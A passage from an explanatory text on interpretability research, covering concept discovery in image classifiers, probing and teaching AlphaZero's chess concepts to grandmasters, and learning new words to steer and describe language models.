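A more useful test took an existing bottleneck method and replaced its list of concepts, generated by a language model, with the discovered phrases. With only five effective concepts, accuracy on the birds rose from 75.8% to 76.3%, and the gains on two other datasets were just as small. For accuracy alone, a good list from a language model is about as useful as a discovered one.

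### Concepts without class names

*S²COPE*, from June 2026, requires neither a list nor the names of the classes. Xiang and colleagues had a vision-language model write 16 descriptions of each of 1,300 unlabelled nature photographs. They rewarded a description *c* of picture *x* by

*reward = log [ exp(s(c, x)/0.07) / sum over all pictures x′ of exp(s(c, x′)/0.07) ]*

where *s* is CLIP's similarity between a text and a picture. Take just two pictures. "Small bird" has a similarity of 0.30 with both, so its reward is log 0.5 = −0.69. "White wing bars" has 0.30 with the right picture and 0.23 with the other, and its reward is −0.31, so training favours it.

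The researchers then collected the model's descriptions of each dataset's training images into a bank of concepts and trained a linear classifier on the CLIP scores. All the methods in the table used the same CLIP model and the same model to write concepts, so the differences come mainly from how each method obtained and used its concepts.

| Method | Birds | Galaxies | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
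| S²COPE | 85.1% | 66.5% | 79.3% |
| Same model before training | 74.8% | 54.1% | 65.3% |
| LaBo | 77.6% | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.0% |

Unlike a list based on class names, these concepts included the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions. Discovering the concepts required no labels, but the repair did, because Xiang and colleagues used records of which photographs came from the collection with patches to decide which concepts to filter on. An analyst who didn't already suspect the patches would have had to notice "orange circular marker" among all the other phrases.

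In a small human check, ten volunteers compared descriptions from before and after training for 39 pictures, which were not a random sample. They did not compare S²COPE with a language-model list. They were also instructed to treat any information about the background as low quality. That is sensible for describing a bird, but a patch beside a lesion is also background, so volunteers who followed the instructions would have marked down the concept that exposed the shortcut.

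## AlphaZero's chess: concepts that people did not already have

A coloured patch beside a skin lesion is an unlisted concept that is easy to name once someone points it out. Chess is a good place to search for concepts that nobody has named yet. Programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, and centuries of recorded games show what people know. Players can also show that they have learned something by finding a better move.

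AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search applies the network to many possible continuations.

### Human ideas in a self-taught player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked in the network for concepts that chess players already use. Many came from Stockfish 8, a strong chess program whose developers had written functions to score things like king safety. The researchers programmed 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Because a computer could label the positions, they could train each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They fitted probes for every concept at every layer, and repeated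 this for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps had passed. After that, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer through the first half of the network and then levelled off.

The researchers also used six of Stockfish's concepts to predict the network's estimate of who will win. Material (the total value of a player's pieces) and space had detectable weights after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had detectable weights only after more than 8,000 steps, and those weights didn't grow substantially until about 32,000. In a separate test that used only piece counts, the relative values of the pieces settled close to the textbook ones after 128,000 steps.

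Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion without the probes. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. He thought this was mainly because it understood material better, and that the next version's main advantage was its understanding of king safety.

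McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. For example, probes could detect "imbalance", a Stockfish score for unequal combinations of pieces, in the network's early layers but not in the last layer before its outputs. The concept also had almost no weight in predicting who would win, so the network probably makes little use of it.

### Where the list ran out

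As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations, then harder. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers. The probes showed that AlphaZero was moving away from these human versions of the concepts, but not what it had replaced them with.

The levelling off after the first half of the network is similarly ambiguous. The later layers may only be choosing a move, or they may be computing something not on the list. McGrath and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, and could not explain most of the factors it found in the later layers.

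The probes' mistakes were more informative. In 12 positions, a probe for Stockfish's total score predicted a score far too high for White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The researchers think AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead and accounts for such captures, whereas Stockfish leaves them to its search. An analyst can therefore find an unlisted concept by studying the inputs on which a probe for a listed concept makes large errors.

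A different kind of chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, also seems to depart from human concepts in its deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The lower accuracy alone doesn't show this, since a network can use a familiar concept in a form that a probe detects poorly.

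### Comparing the chosen line with a rejected one

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. To decide which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the last of the network's main body, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The layer that chooses moves also had a higher count for AlphaZero's games, but the difference was smaller. The number of directions is only a crude measure of the number of concepts, but these differences gave the researchers a reason to search the two layers.

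They also needed positions where advanced knowledge matters, so they took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, and kept positions from its games where the two disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred *line* (a sequence of moves and replies) and others that it rejects. Let *z*⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after move *t* of the preferred line, *z*⁻ₜ the activations after move *t* of a rejected one, and *T* the length of the line. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

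*minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T*

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. The researchers minimise it to set most of those numbers to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one after every move. A vector of zeros would satisfy this, so a working version needs a margin, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher.

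Here is an invented case with three activations and two moves:

| Move | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 3) | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 1) |

The vector (2, −1, 0) puts the preferred line ahead by 2 after the first move and by 3 after the second, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 3. The vector (1, 0, 0) puts the preferred line ahead by 1 after each move, and its entries add up to only 1, so the method returns (1, 0, 0).

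A line can also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues then reverse the inequality. They also add more rejected lines to narrow down the possible answers. Some of these branch off from the preferred line after its first or second move. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

A CAV depends on examples that a person collected and labelled, whereas this method takes its labels from AlphaZero's decisions. Nobody has to know what the concept is. But the method can probably find some vector for almost any pair of lines, because layer 19 has 16,384 activations, presumably far more than there are conditions to satisfy. Many of these vectors will apply to only one position or describe something players already know.

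### Can a weaker network learn it?

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and expect knowledge to be teachable. For each vector, they searched for other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on that vector than a rejected line. They call these positions *prototypes* and split them at random into a teaching set and a test set.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero from the same training run. It was the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, a rule meant to select a student that could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. The student then trained on the teaching set to match the probabilities that the finished program assigned to each move. The test measured how often the two chose the same best move in prototypes the student had not seen.

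After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first student did as well on unseen prototypes as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. A control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The students taught with prototypes also improved more than the others on random positions. Prototypes therefore seem to be good teaching material in general, and a student's progress on them isn't all due to learning one particular concept.

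### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter compares each vector with the directions that the layer uses for human games and for AlphaZero's. The researchers take *k* of the directions from each collection, rebuild *v* as closely as possible from each set, and compare the errors:

*novelty score = (squared error using human directions) − (squared error using AlphaZero directions)*

Suppose *v* is (3, 4), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves an error of 16. AlphaZero's leaves an error of 9, so the score is 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first filter, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

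Grandmasters may know a concept that rarely appears in human games but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent with a clock running. The comparison may also favour accepting concepts as new, because the researchers found the vectors in AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective, since any complex chess idea will be related to some known one. They chose this measure to avoid arguing about descriptions.

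The two filters show that a concept's examples are useful and unusual, but not that AlphaZero would have chosen a different line without the concept.

### The long way to e3

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move White's bishop to e3, a natural move that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

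Black's pawn move weakens the squares around the king, though at first AlphaZero seems only to have given Black a free move. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. When players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate attack, but here White continues to bring out pieces and stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

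A second position for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later offers the pawn directly in front of its king to gain space. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that it is not obvious exactly what the two positions share. They also linked the vector to the named concepts of gaining space and recapturing material. Strong players already know each of these ideas, but AlphaZero combines them at times and in ways that are new.

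### Four grandmasters

The four players who took part had all held world championship titles. The study had three phases:

1. Each player tried to find the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player tried new positions that exemplified the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which positions shared a concept, and each player was tested on a different set of concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

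| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match the counts. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On the concept with the bishop and the queen sacrifice, the player went from none correct out of four to two.

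### What the improvement could mean

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error is too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but much weaker than the seven calculated from the published error. A sign test gives even weaker evidence. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

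Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the concepts. All the players saw AlphaZero's solutions between the two tests, and there was no control group. A player who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may learn to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet, surprising one. That would raise the score on new positions even if the player didn't understand what connects them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that such experienced players are less prone to it because they look for non-obvious moves anyway. The first player's improvement from none correct to five is hard to reconcile with that defence. The player either partly learned three difficult concepts or adjusted to the kind of answer the puzzles required.

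The control used for the networks would also have worked for the players. Half of them could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, then taken the same final test. With only four players, each could instead have studied some concepts and been tested on both those and others. Better results on the concepts they had studied would suggest that those concepts had helped.

The scoring also has a weakness, since agreeing with AlphaZero is not quite the same as playing well. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different starting points and looked at a well-known opening in which experts consider two replies for Black about equally good. Before any search, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86 to 89%. A strong preference may therefore be specific to one network. The search and the requirement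 that rejected lines be clearly worse should remove many such cases, but a grandmaster could still have chosen a sound third option.

Players can also learn to solve similar positions without fully grasping a concept. Someone who understands when to provoke a pawn move should also know when doing so wastes time. The test did not check this, because AlphaZero's plan was the right answer in every position. It also did not measure whether the players could use the idea in their own games months later or teach it to someone else. The study does show that some of the best players in the world missed these moves, and that they found more moves of the same kind after studying examples. This is better evidence than the researchers' own descriptions of the concepts could be, because the players had to find the moves themselves rather than just agree with a description.

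*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of AlphaZero. Poupart trained an SAE on pairs of good and poor lines, reserving some entries for what the lines share and others for what distinguishes them. A linear probe on the distinguishing entries separated good lines from poor ones with an F1 score of 0.57, hardly better than the 0.54 from the shared entries. The two entries that Poupart picked by hand to illustrate seem to concern protecting pieces and threats from rooks, which are both ideas that beginners learn. The study did not include a test with players, which could have shown whether the dictionary contained anything new to them.

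### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from positions, without names for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that learning this way will not be enough in general and that people will need to coin words. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that the differences will grow as machines surpass people. They therefore treat understanding a machine as a problem of communication, and people invent words when they have to communicate about something new and complicated.

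A word is easier to use repeatedly than a long explanation, and it can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Useful words also tend to have a convenient level of detail. "Doomscrolling" is more specific than "activity", but leaves out which phone and which news. Chess players already talk about forks and pins because explaining each one afresh would make conversation impractical.

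Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary to show that people and the model can use a word to communicate a concept. The model receives each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers write prompts that contain the new word and pair each with two responses, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding to make the first response more likely than the second, so the model behaves as it did before on prompts without the word.

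The first demonstration concerned answer length. Google's model Gemma never produced answers of the requested length when prompted to "ensure" that a response had, for example, 600 to 1,000 words. When a learned word replaced "ensure", many more answers met the limits.

The second concerned variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would have a 69% chance of finding the right number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 tries. The researchers had trained a word for diversity on ordinary questions, using pairs in which the preferred response was a fresh one from a stronger model. Adding that word to the prompt made the guesses vary much more and sharply raised the chance of success.

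Both demonstrations teach a human concept to a machine, and only a third, smaller one teaches a machine's concept to people. The researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The "extremely" good answers were effusive, and the others included refusals to give a recipe for tiramisu. These ratings are mildly surprising, but people already have the words "effusive" and "refusal" to describe the difference.

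### Do ordinary words suffice?

Hewitt and colleagues also state the opposing view that combinations of existing words can describe anything a person could understand. People often extend their knowledge by combining things they already know, and on this view researchers need better methods of translation, not a larger vocabulary. The reply is that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to think with. Later experiments support the opposing view more than that reply suggests.

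In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word for each of seven simple behaviours in a small version of Gemma, then asked the model what each word meant. A stronger model condensed its answers into a plain-English description, which the researchers put in the prompt in place of the word. They also tried single-word synonyms the model had suggested. The table shows how much each closed the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. For single-sentence answers, the usual response averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, so closing 98% of the gap means answering in about two sentences.

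| Behaviour | Learned word | Plain description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The learned words did better than the descriptions on average only because of one behaviour, using the word "like" a lot. Without it, the averages are 90% for the words and 92% for the descriptions. That behaviour is easy to express in English, so the difference came from the model failing to describe what it had learned, not from a limit of the language.

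*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared learned words with ordinary instructions more directly, in another small model. For short answers, an instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and a learned word closed 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the figures were 85.7% for the instruction and 69.2% for the learned word. Using both learned words in one prompt kept the answers fairly short, but the score for suiting children fell to 23.4%. This counts against the claim that new words combine easily, at least when researchers train them separately. One explicit goal of *Skill Neologisms* (2026) is to combine new words without training them together.

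All of these behaviours were already human concepts, so it's no surprise that human words could describe them. A fairer test of whether new words are useful is to train one for something people can't easily specify. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this property but can't explain how to write such an answer. Prompts with the learned word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. The researchers trained the word jointly with words for "short" and "numerical", and asking for all three properties together also worked better with the words (0.48 against 0.39 on a combined score). People still learned nothing from the word about what makes an answer probable.

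In the same experiments, an English word seemed to have a private meaning. Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for its single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. They don't report asking any people, and some people might also guess that a lack answer should leave things out. Still, the case is a good reason to check a name by its effects, even when it is a familiar word.

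*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) proposes a test for whether a new concept is worth having. For each problem in a family, it measures the length of the shortest solution that someone can find with limited effort. The concept's definition and the solutions that use it must together be shorter than the solutions without it, and the concept must also make some problems solvable that were previously out of reach. Suppose a chess plan takes 40 words to explain, and a one-word name for it takes 60 words to define. Defining the name and using it twice takes 62 words, compared with 80 for explaining the plan twice. By this measure, a name soon saves words if the concept recurs.

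The grandmaster study is evidence only about the second requirement. After studying examples, players solved more positions of a kind they had mostly failed to solve before, without having a name for what the positions shared. An experiment could test whether a name helps by giving two groups of players the same positions and giving only one group a word for what they have in common.
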